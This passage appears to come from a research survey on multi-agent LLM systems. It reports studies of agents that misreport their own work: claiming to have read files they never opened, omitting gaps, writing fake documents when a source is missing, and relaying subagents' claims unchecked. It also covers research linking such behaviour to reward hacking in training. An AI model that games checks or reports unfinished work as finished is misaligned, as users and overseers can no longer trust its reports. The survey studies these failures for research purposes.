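One of the fabrication incidents began with a malformed character in text from the web. A nightly job has a language model extract points of interest from about 290 notes, and a model then looks for patterns across them. The character cut short a request to the first model, and the server returned HTTP error 400, which means it could not understand the request.

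The job's logging function wrote this error to the same output channel as its results, and the script that collected the results stored it among them. The second step therefore received lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" instead of points from the notes. The model, which had been told to find themes, wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The system then sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

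Wu calls this behavior, in which the system turns an internal error into fluent, fitting but false output, "fail-plausible". Like a gray failure, it deprives a monitor of the signal it needs, but it also gives the reader a false signal, making people less likely to look further. The most important fix was a single redirection operator that sent error messages to a separate channel, so the model never received them as data. Wu also added instructions against making things up, but regards them as the last line of defense.

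One of the four incidents weakens Wu's claim that fabrication is specific to systems built on language models. When a model call failed, a simple script filled the weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. The review looked plausible enough that nobody noticed for weeks. Fabrication therefore doesn't require a language model, though a language model can imitate success much more convincingly and from material that no programmer anticipated.

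### Failures with no error to pass on

There was an error message at the start of the Hugging Face incident, but in many other failures no component produces one. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *MAESTRO*, a test suite for multi-agent systems, that about 75% of failures were silent, meaning the run ended without an explicit error and the answer only looked usable.

The figure describes a different kind of failure from a lost message. In the relevant part of the study, three system designs answered the same questions, and a language model judged the answers. Missing or underspecified answers made up 48% of the failures and wrong facts 28%, and together they make up the silent share. Another 16% were empty answers, which the totals treat as explicit failures. Only exceptions and timeouts, about 8%, clearly produced a hard signal. Since an orchestrator can easily mistake an empty answer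 for a clean result, it would be reasonable to count empty answers as silent too, which would raise the silent share to 91%.

The models were small, such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and well behind those of late 2026, so neither figure is a good estimate for current systems. The figures also don't measure how likely a failure notice is to be lost, because the wrong answers came with no notice. Repairing every channel between subagents and orchestrator would not make such failures visible.

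Ma and colleagues also asked other language models to identify the failures in finished runs. These judges saw only the text, so they had trouble recognizing exceptions and timeouts. One system had repeatedly produced the right answer in a review loop without ever delivering it, and a judge could mistake such a run for a success. An orchestrator that reads only its subagents' text has the same disadvantage.

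### How the losses multiply

Even a small chance of losing a subagent's failure notice at each level compounds quickly. If each level above the subagent independently passes the notice on with probability r, the notice survives d levels with probability rᵈ.

| Chance that one level passes the notice on | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
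| 90% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |

If each level passes on 80% of failure notices, about half are lost after three levels. For 95% to get through four levels, each level would have to pass on about 98.7%.

Adding subagents also makes a success report less reliable. If each of 20 subagents fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all succeed is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At least one fails in the other 64% of runs. Suppose the orchestrator reports 80% of those runs as complete successes, along with every run that really succeeded. Out of 100 runs, it then reports about 87 successes, of which 36 are real and 51 are false, so a success report is true only 41% of the time.

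The 80% is an illustrative assumption. If the orchestrator hid only 20% of the flawed runs, a success report would be true 74% of the time. Using six subagents instead of 20 would also help, raising the figure to 78% with 80% of flawed runs still hidden.

A fixed 80% also applies equally to a run with one failed subagent and a run with ten, although ten failures should be harder to miss. It is more realistic to calculate the chance for each notice separately. If the 20 subagents sit below three levels that each pass on 80% of notices, 51% reach the user. With a 5% failure rate, the chance that a given subagent fails and the user hears of it is 0.05 × 0.512, or 2.56%. The user hears of no failure in 0.9744²⁰, or 60%, of runs, but all 20 subagents succeed in only 36%. A report that mentions no failures is therefore correct about 60% of the time (0.36 / 0.60).

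These figures all assume that subagents fail independently, but subagents often fail together because they share a model, a tool or a quota. In Wu's system, an automated edit put the same faulty line into eight job scripts and disabled the same safeguard in all eight. In the extreme case, all 20 subagents would fail together in 5% of runs and all succeed in the other 95%. If 80% of the failed runs were reported as successes, 96% of success reports would be true. The average number of failed subagents per run would still be one, but each false report would omit 20 failures instead of one or two.

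The levels are not independent either, because some notices are harder to overlook than others. If 80% of notices always get through and the rest are dropped at the first level, 80% reach the final report at any depth, which is much better than the table suggests. Rewording has the opposite effect, because each pass can make a notice vaguer and easier for the next level to omit. An orchestrator may also retry a failed subagent successfully, in which case leaving out the first attempt does not make the report false.

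## How often do agents report unfinished work as finished?

Some failures never reach the top of a hierarchy because the agent that failed didn't report them. Subagent D, for example, stopped after four of its ten files and answered "No issues found". Several research teams have measured how often agents describe unfinished work as finished. Most studied agents that report to a person, but a subagent's last message to its orchestrator is the same kind of report, and the orchestrator builds its aggregate report from such messages. Published rates range from 0.1% to 80%, mainly because the teams counted different things.

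### Twelve models and five file reviews

The experiment closest to D's case is OverclaimBench (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*). It gave twelve models five review jobs: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100), a release check on a payments service (221), a check of mathematical proofs (240) and a planning brief based on a software team's backlog (519).

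Nothing in these jobs was broken or missing. Each job fit in the context window of all eight proprietary models, so none of those models had to skip files. The instructions didn't pressure the agent to claim success, and they included a request to report how it had scoped its review. The proprietary models ran in their makers' coding tools, and the four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except for the three code reviews that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

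A program measured which files each agent had read. For each file, it listed the lines that appear in no other file of the same job. It counted the file as touched if any of those lines turned up in a tool result, whether the agent or one of its subagents opened the file, searched it or printed it along with others. This rule is very lenient, because one line is enough to credit a whole file.

If the agent had touched every file, the run counted as complete. Otherwise a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final reply and any saved report with the list of untouched files. It labeled the run an admission if the agent disclosed the gap, an omission if the agent left it out, and an overclaim if the agent falsely claimed to have read everything. Smyth and colleagues call both omissions and overclaims "misleading". They had the model label each incomplete run eight times, and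 all eight labels matched in 91% of cases. Most disagreements were between omission and overclaim, which does not affect the misleading rate.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). They misled the reader in 622 of those runs (80.4%), by overclaiming in 409 and by omission in 213.

Someone who has only the final report can see whether the agent disclosed missing files, but not whether the run was complete. They need to know how often a report that discloses no missing files comes from a complete run. If none of the complete runs disclosed missing files, 988 reports gave no sign of them, and 366 of those reports (37%) came from complete runs.

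| Model | Complete | Admission | Omission | Overclaim | Complete, out of reports that disclosed no gap |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 51% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 37% |
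| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 23% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 23% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 0% |
| All | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 37% |

Even for the best model, when a report disclosed no gap, the work was complete only slightly more than half the time. An explicit claim to have read everything was not much better evidence. That claim was true in at most 47% of cases (366 of 775), a figure that assumes all 366 complete runs made it.

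The models misled in different ways. Opus 5 always either disclosed a gap or denied it. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention the files it had skipped.

In one extreme overclaim, Sonnet 5 touched one of the 240 files in a proof review and reported that it had read all 240 in full. A report can also mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6-terra correctly wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file does not put its contents into the model's context, and the contents of 85 modules never entered it. In another run, Opus 5 reported honestly, listing the 74 proofs it had read line by line and calling the 113 unread ones in the largest folder the main gap in its report.

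### Missed defects

Each job contained one to four planted defects, so Smyth and colleagues could check whether the unread files mattered. They scored every defect in every run.

| Type of run | Defects missed |
| :- | -: |
| Complete | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Omission | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Overclaim | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admission | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Overclaiming runs missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of complete runs. Runs whose reports disclosed a gap missed even more, but readers of those reports knew the work was unfinished. Together, the 988 runs whose reports disclosed no gap missed 45% of the defects.

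These rates pool five jobs, so they do not show that overclaiming causes agents to miss defects. Jobs in which agents are more likely to skip files may also have defects that are harder to find. Most of the difference came from whether agents had read the right lines. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines that reveal it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not.

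Complete runs still missed a third of the defects, partly because the touch rule can count a run as complete when the agent has read only some of the lines. In 17.8% of complete runs, the agent read less than half of them. An agent can also read a defect and not notice it, which checking the list of opened files would not catch. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof. In the runs that approved the proof, the model's report restated the faulty step in its correct form and described every step as justified, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without a justification.

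Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to all agent tasks. They tested only five jobs and made them demanding, with large collections and evidence spread over several files, because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaims. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the true rates could be higher. The lenient touch rule also makes the rates conservative, since an agent that saw one line of every file could claim a full review without the claim being counted as misleading.

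### When a tool is broken

Unlike D, subagent E could not have done the work, because its file tool failed. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built 200 tasks with obstacles of this kind. They disabled tools, supplied irrelevant files or asked for nonexistent documents, then checked whether the agent mentioned the problem. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well out of date.

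| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average over 11 models |
| :- | :- | -: |
| File-reading tool disabled | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| File lacks the needed information | Answered without reporting the gap | 76.4% |
| File unreadable, similar file nearby | Used the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% |
| No download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% |
| Requested document does not exist | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% |

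When the document did not exist, the agents wrote a fake version to disk in 45% of cases, without marking it as fake. If an orchestrator checked only that the file existed, the check would pass.

Models varied widely in how often they reported problems. With the reading tool disabled, GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. GPT-5's reporting also depended on the obstacle. It always disclosed that a document did not exist, but it failed to report a broken reading tool 62.5% of the time.

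The wording of the request also affected how often agents reported problems. Many tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as a choice between several options. When Guo and colleagues dropped this requirement for three models, the share of unreported problems fell from 87.5% to 47.5%, from 95% to 72.5% and from 87.5% to 52.5%. Programs often require subagents to answer in a fixed format because it is easy to process. If the format has no place for "I could not open the file", it may cause some of the false answers.

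### Claims of success after a failed task

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that could have finished their tasks but did not. The main data come from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. A program scores the agent's success by comparing the final state of the system with the correct state. The agent's closing message does not affect the score, so Advani could compare the two.

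Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. They claimed success in the closing message of 616 failed runs (36%), acknowledged the failure in 753 (44%) and were ambiguous in the remaining 361. These counts come from automatic labels based on the messages' wording, which agreed with manual checks of 200 messages 91.5% of the time.

False success made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also inspect and change the system. An agent may be less likely to claim that a phone works when the customer can check it. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain gave the customer this access, and it contained only 15 false successes.

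In a second test on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents reported success in 75.8% of failed runs. This figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o. It excludes runs that ended without a status and agent designs that always report success.

Claims of success were much more reliable in tau2-bench than clean reports were in OverclaimBench, because the tau2-bench agents usually succeeded. If they claimed success in all 8,146 successful runs, about 93% of their success claims were true. Counting every ambiguous message as a false claim lowers this to 89%.

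Agents' admissions of failure may be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. One builder, GPT-5.6 Sol, vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run.

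### Reports from real work

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks, but those tasks may not resemble ordinary work. Several teams have used SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents in public repositories, to study reports that people relied on.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a sample of 435 reports, each from a separate SWE-chat session, with the record preceding each report. It found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and two or more in 100 of those. A claim is unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record supports, so some unfaithful claims may be true.

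Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims to find out what agents get wrong. A developer had challenged each claim, and the agent had then admitted it was inaccurate or unsupported.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
| :- | -: | :- |
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | "Done", although the agent had pushed the changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A count of 14 to-do files when there were ten |
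| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | A guess about the cause of silent audio, stated as fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A health check on the old version, cited as proof that the new one worked |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because a claim can belong to several categories. They may not match the mix in all reports, since a developer is more likely to notice a missing feature than a wrong explanation.

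Most of these agents had done real work. One agent merged the changes and passed 225 tests, then pushed them to the wrong place and wrote "Done". Another tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and told the user it would start normally, but it hung on the next attempt. An orchestrator looking for signs of activity, such as edits or passing tests, would find plenty in both cases.

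*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identified 16,118 problems that developers had raised with an agent in a larger set of 20,574 sessions, including those in SWE-chat. In 22.6% of these problems, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. That share grew over time even as problems overall became less common. The data don't include false reports that no developer noticed.

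The lowest rates come from the research organization Transluce. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used a language model to look for severe overselling in about 8,600 sessions from two collections, SWE-chat and Transluce's own. An agent oversells when it makes its work sound more complete or better verified than it is, and a case is severe if it is flagrant or has serious consequences. In one example, an agent deleted a test that it could not convert and then announced that it had converted the whole set. Zhang found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. The headline figure of about 2% covers only SWE-chat, and the rate over both collections is about 1%.

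### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
| :- | :- | :- | -: |
| Smyth and colleagues | A gap that the agent hid or denied | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | A failure that the agent did not report | Tasks with a disabled reading tool | 62.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | 435 reports from real sessions | 37.2% |
| Advani | A claim of success | 1,730 failed customer-service runs | 36% |
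| Tang and colleagues | An inaccurate self-report | 16,118 problems that developers raised | 22.6% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 3,627 Transluce sessions | 0.1% |

Much of the spread in these rates comes from the choice of denominator. Smyth and colleagues divide by incomplete reviews and Advani by failed runs, so neither headline rate depends directly on how often agents fall short. As a share of all runs, the misleading rate in OverclaimBench is 54.6% and the false-success rate in tau2-bench is 6.2%. The gap is wider on this measure because agents left two-thirds of the reviews incomplete but failed only 18% of the customer-service runs.

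This also means that the 37% figure for clean reports in OverclaimBench will not hold for easier work. Suppose an agent leaves only 5% of its jobs incomplete and still misleads the reader in 80.4% of those. It then sends a misleading report in about 4% of all jobs, and about 96% of its clean reports are for complete jobs. That share is higher only because the agent leaves fewer jobs incomplete. To judge how far to trust a clean report, an orchestrator therefore needs to estimate how often its subagents leave that kind of job incomplete.

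The severity threshold matters most when comparing the SWE-chat rates of Yang and colleagues and of Zhang, which differ by a factor of about 20. Yang and colleagues count a report as unfaithful even if it only gets the number of to-do files wrong, an error that would hardly count as severe under Zhang's definition, which was tuned to avoid false alarms. Both rates could be correct, with roughly a third of reports containing something the record does not support and one session in fifty containing overselling that is blatant or does serious damage.

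The effect of task choice is harder to isolate, because no team ran the same agents on all of these tasks. Two newer benchmarks vary the conditions within a task. In *DecepEval* (2026), agents on all three types of task deceived more often when given an inducement than under neutral conditions. In one case, an agent in the neutral condition truthfully reported that it had not delivered an implementation. *AgentDecept* (2026) pairs 477 tasks that put the agent under pressure with versions that do not. Deception was most common when the pressure came from an authority's instruction or from corrupted tools and files. Longer runs did not consistently contain more deception.

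### Possible causes in training

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a researcher's account of working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, describes agents that claimed to have finished but, when asked directly whether they had completed the full instructions, immediately replied that they had not. Some agents may simply lose track of what they did, but if these cases are typical, the model often had the information and left it out of the report for some other reason.

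The leading explanation is that training rewards apparent success. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. If the grader cannot distinguish finished work from a convincing description of it, a false claim of completion scores higher than an honest admission that the work is unfinished.

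Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested this mechanism directly on small models in *Honesty Is a Race*. In one of their tasks, a model must decide whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, and it earns a reward r only if a checker confirms the input. If it answers "correct", it always earns a reward b, even when the program is buggy, because the checker does not verify that answer.

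Let p be the probability that the model's failing input is valid. On a buggy program, an honest attempt earns p × r on average and a bluff earns b, so honesty pays better only if

p × r / b > 1.

If a confirmed bug and an unchecked "correct" earn the same reward, bluffing earns more than honesty for any model that sometimes makes mistakes. One model started with p = 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed bug had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unchecked "correct" for honesty to earn more.

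The training runs largely followed this rule. Many runs below the threshold ended with the model bluffing on nearly everything, and no run above it did. Some runs that started just below the threshold recovered because the model got better at finding valid inputs. The full condition has another term, because learning to answer "correct" for sound programs also pushes the model toward bluffing on buggy ones. This effect is strongest early on, so runs just above the threshold became less honest before they improved. Raising the reward for honesty too far also caused errors. At three times the break-even point, both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

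D's "No issues found" is like the unchecked "correct" because a grader can confirm a reported defect more easily than it can confirm that there are none. Still, Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with at most a few billion parameters to give verdicts on short problems, not to report on hours of their own work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger model, OpenAI's o3, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. Each copy was then given a coding task that was hard to finish without a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not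 to use that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to regulators. These results show that a model's beliefs about its grader can change how honest it is, and suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened this effect in o3. They do not show that o3's real graders rewarded false reports. However, according to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributes o3's false accounts of its actions to graders that credited attempts that only looked successful.

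Claims of success can mislead graders. Advani found that language models acting as judges rated runs with confident closing messages as more complete, whatever the actual outcome. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to simulate software environments that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a judge without making it more accurate.

Smyth and colleagues propose an alternative, goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that coincides with the intended one throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known agent that was trained to collect a coin in a video game and learned to run to the right instead. If an agent's training tasks were short enough that it always did the work it reported, its graders never had to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it. The agent might then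 have learned to produce reports of completion, which would become visible only on a job as tedious as reading 240 proofs. Unlike the first explanation, this one does not require any grader to have been fooled. There is no direct evidence that it explains overclaiming, because nobody has trained an agent only on tasks where work and report always matched and then given it longer ones.

The timing of rewards may also contribute. Developers often give a single reward at the end of a run, so if the run scores well, training reinforces everything in it, including skipped files and a false summary. Smyth and colleagues note that this doesn't favor overclaiming by itself, and nobody has tested its effect on overclaiming directly. A grader that gives one score at the end can still read the whole trace first and penalize a report that doesn't match it.

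## What does an orchestrator do with its subagents' reports?

The orchestrator reads a subagent's report before the user does, so a false report does not have to reach the user. The orchestrator could ask for evidence, give the same files to another subagent, or warn the user that nobody has confirmed the work. An honest report of a failure helps the user only if the orchestrator passes it on.

An orchestrator can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can drop a reported failure, as when subagent D writes "I read only four of my ten files" and the aggregate report still reads "All 60 files reviewed." It can also accept a false success, as when D writes "No issues found" without mentioning the six files it didn't read, and the orchestrator counts all ten as reviewed. The user sees the same sentence either way. The orchestrator can avoid the first error by keeping what D reported, but avoiding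 the second requires information that D's message does not contain.

### Reviews with and without subagents

Smyth and colleagues used the five file reviews in OverclaimBench to test how delegation affects a final report. Six models each did every review 20 times with subagents and 20 times without, for 1,200 runs in total. The instructions differed in one passage, which told the agent either to give substantial parts of the work to subagents and combine their findings or to do everything itself, and every agent complied.

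Delegation made the reviews more thorough. With subagents, the agents touched 97.3% of the files on average, compared with 86.9% without, and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, compared with 49.9%. Of the 600 reviews in each condition, 195 were incomplete with subagents and 342 without.

But the reports on those incomplete reviews misled the reader more often when agents used subagents, in 93.8% of cases compared with 80.7% for agents working alone. The share rose from 65% to 88% in the three Claude models and stayed near 100% in the three GPT models.

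The first number in each table cell is for agents working alone, and the second is for agents with subagents. The last column assumes that no complete review disclosed a gap.

| Model | Incomplete reviews, out of 100 | Misleading reports | Complete, out of reports that disclosed no gap |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 → 57 | 45 → 48 | 37% → 47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 → 6 | 21 → 5 | 77% → 95% |
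| Claude Fable 5 | 57 → 22 | 37 → 22 | 54% → 78% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 61 → 22 | 58 → 20 | 40% → 80% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 75 → 64 | 70 → 64 | 26% → 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 47 → 24 | 45 → 24 | 54% → 76% |
| All | 342 → 195 | 276 → 183 | 48% → 69% |

With delegation, when the final report disclosed no gap, the review was complete 69% of the time, compared with 48% for agents working alone. This improvement came entirely from the extra work. Honest admissions of gaps fell from 66 to 12, so a reader who saw only the final report could rarely tell which reviews were incomplete.

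The kind of misleading report also changed. Explicit false claims of full coverage fell from 207 to 98, while reports that left out the gap rose from 69 to 85. Incomplete reviews missed an average of about 23% of the files when one agent worked alone and about 8% when it had subagents. A smaller gap is probably easier to overlook or to treat as not worth mentioning.

The rise from 80.7% to 93.8% may overstate delegation's effect on honesty, because the two figures cover different sets of reviews. With delegation, the agents may have completed many of the reviews whose gaps a single agent would have admitted, leaving a larger share of misleading reports among the reviews that were still incomplete.

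### Which agent lost the gap?

The experiment scored only the final report, so it cannot show whether the orchestrators dropped reported failures or believed false successes. If a file went unread, its subagent may have claimed to have read it, or may have told the orchestrator, which then left the gap out of the final report. The orchestrator may also never have assigned the file, in which case every subagent could truthfully report that it had finished.

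The results don't show how much of the nondisclosure was due to the subagents and how much to the orchestrators. The final reports disclosed about 6% of the gaps. If subagents disclosed 19% of them, the rate for agents working alone, then the orchestrators dropped about two-thirds of the gaps reported to them. But if subagents disclosed only 6%, the orchestrators passed on everything they received. Better orchestrators would help a great deal in the first case, but hardly at all in the second unless they also checked the subagents' work.

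An agent that works alone has the results of its own tool calls in its context, so if it claims to have read a file it never opened, it contradicts evidence it already has. An orchestrator has only its subagents' final messages, so it may repeat a false claim without any evidence against it. The reader is equally misled in both cases, but training the orchestrator to describe its own actions accurately would not prevent the orchestrator's error.

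Smyth and colleagues saved the subagents' sessions as well as the orchestrators'. Researchers could therefore compare each subagent's last message with what the subagent had read, and then with the final report, to find where each gap stopped being mentioned.

### Failures the orchestrator never hears about

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler job, looking up facts on the web. It tested four models on the release years of books, the ages of Nobel Prize winners, countries' economic growth and the launch years of products. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In two others, an orchestrator without web access sent questions to subagents and received only their final answers. One orchestrator had to delegate every question, while the other could also answer from memory.

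For facts from before the models' training data ended, the three setups were about equally accurate, at 74–77%. For newer facts, the single agent scored 75%, the orchestrator that had to delegate scored 66%, and the one that could choose whether to delegate scored 64%. The models were from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these gaps may be larger or smaller in current systems.

Failed page visits may explain part of the difference. When a website refused access, the single agent answered about 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, whereas an orchestrator learns of it only if the subagent mentions it. However, the refusals affected different questions in each setup, and some sets of questions may have been harder.

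In one run, an orchestrator told a subagent to get a growth figure from the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The subagent did not report the block, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into it again. This differs from dropping a reported failure or accepting a false success, because the orchestrator detected that the answer was missing but had no information about why. Stojanovska and colleagues give this as an example and do not measure how often it happened.

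Another run does contain a false success. The user had asked about a 2026 novel, but GPT-5, as orchestrator, asked its subagent for the release year of a film called *The Calamity Club*. The subagent found the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and the orchestrator used that guess as its final answer.

Sometimes the subagent's report was correct but the orchestrator had asked the wrong question. When GPT-5 was asked about the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, it sent its subagent to find the year of a song with the same title. The subagent correctly answered 2015. Checking the subagent's work against its instructions would not have caught the error, because the instructions themselves were wrong.

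Orchestrators can also reject correct answers. In one case, a subagent correctly reported that a book came out in 2016, and the orchestrator overruled it in favor of 2022. This was rare. Orchestrators openly challenged about 3% of all answers but no more than 0.3% of correct ones, which implies that most of their challenges were to wrong answers. They more often sent out the same question again, which they did after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones. Repeating a question may catch a mistake, but it also duplicates work when the first answer was correct.

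An obvious remedy is to tell subagents to report failures. Stojanovska and colleagues tested this on the questions about economic growth in 2025 by instructing subagents to list every page they could not open.

| Model | Setup | Accuracy without the instruction | With it |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| GPT-5 | Optional delegation | 43% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | Forced delegation | 35% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS | Optional delegation | 70% | 62% |
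| GPT-OSS | Forced delegation | 73% | 64% |

GPT-5 closed only about a sixth of the gap to its single-agent score of 89%, and GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, got worse. Each score comes from 30 prompts and has a margin of error of eight to ten points, so all four changes could be due to chance. The test also measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the subagents ignored the instruction or the orchestrators received the failure reports and used them poorly.

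### Warnings that summaries leave out

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) compared what a subagent reported with what the orchestrator then concluded. Agents answered questions from a collection of files that contained a true account and a false one. A careful reader could tell from the false account's origin that it was doubtful. When Claude Opus 5 read the files itself, it pointed out the problem in all 180 runs and accepted the false account once.

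In another 180 runs, Opus 5 had to rely on a subagent that used a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The subagent's report mentioned the doubtful origin in only 96 of those runs, and Opus 5 accepted the false account 75 times.

| Subagent's report | Runs | Runs in which Opus 5 accepted the false account |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Kept the warning | 96 | 21 (22%) |
| Left the warning out | 84 | 54 (64%) |

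The orchestrator made both of its errors here too, but about a doubtful source instead of unfinished work. In 54 runs, Opus 5 believed a report that contained no warning. In the other 21, it had the warning but still accepted the false account.

If Opus 5 had always received the warning and had reacted as it did in those 96 runs, it would have accepted the false account about 39 times out of 180. Better summaries would then have prevented only about half of the errors, because reading about a problem in a summary did not protect Opus 5 as well as reading the files did.

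That estimate assumes the warning itself made the difference. Wang and Mannby did not control which reports kept it, and the subagent may have kept it mainly on easier questions. In a second test, with a different false account, Opus 5 went wrong in 4 of 55 runs with the warning and 16 of 125 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Delegation often lost a warning when the subagent's model was weaker than the orchestrator's, but rarely when it was as strong. When both agents used Opus 5, the orchestrator made no errors in 180 runs. In two other pieces of agent software, orchestrators with equally strong subagents made errors in 1 of 180 runs and 11 of 540.

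Opus 5 also did less checking when it delegated, averaging 3.2 turns with tools, compared with 6.3 when it read the files itself. Wang and Mannby hypothesize that delegation removes the occasion to check a claim more than the ability. But an orchestrator that delegates reading will use fewer tools anyway, so the lower count alone is not enough to confirm their hypothesis.

### Claims passed on without a check

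Orchestrators outside the laboratory may do the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic asked to compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal records. Mythos 5 noted that the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it orchestrates other agents, although internal reports and early measurements suggested that Opus 5 can relay subagents' claims to users without verifying them.

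Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to analyze multi-agent settings in future. The card gives no rate for unverified claims, but it reports that Opus 5 became substantially better at disclosing its own bad or lazy behavior. A model can therefore improve this way and still pass on other agents' claims unchecked.

When a subagent's claim is true, an orchestrator does no harm by relaying it unchecked. In the OverclaimBench experiment, Opus 5 produced only five misleading reports in 100 runs with subagents, mainly because its teams left only six reviews incomplete. Five of the six reports on those reviews misled the reader.

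In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues published MAST, an early classification of failures in multi-agent systems. According to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, MAST drew on more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks and made weak verification one of its three groups of failures, alongside poor system design and misalignment between agents. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* criticizes existing classifications for depending on visible signs of trouble, such as a crash or an unfinished task. An orchestrator that has accepted a false report of success may show no such sign.

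That study traced security flaws through teams in which agents played different roles, such as planner, engineer and reviewer. In one case, a team had to write code that opens files at a user's request. Such code must keep users out of files they have no right to see, but the planner left this requirement out when it divided up the task. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer checked that the code worked and approved it.

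No agent in this chain had a failure to report. The engineer could truthfully have said that it had carried out the plan, and the reviewer that the code did what the plan required. A rule that every agent must report its failures would not have helped, because the safety requirement was already missing from the plan. To catch the omission, the reviewer would have had to return to the original task and work out what safe code needed.

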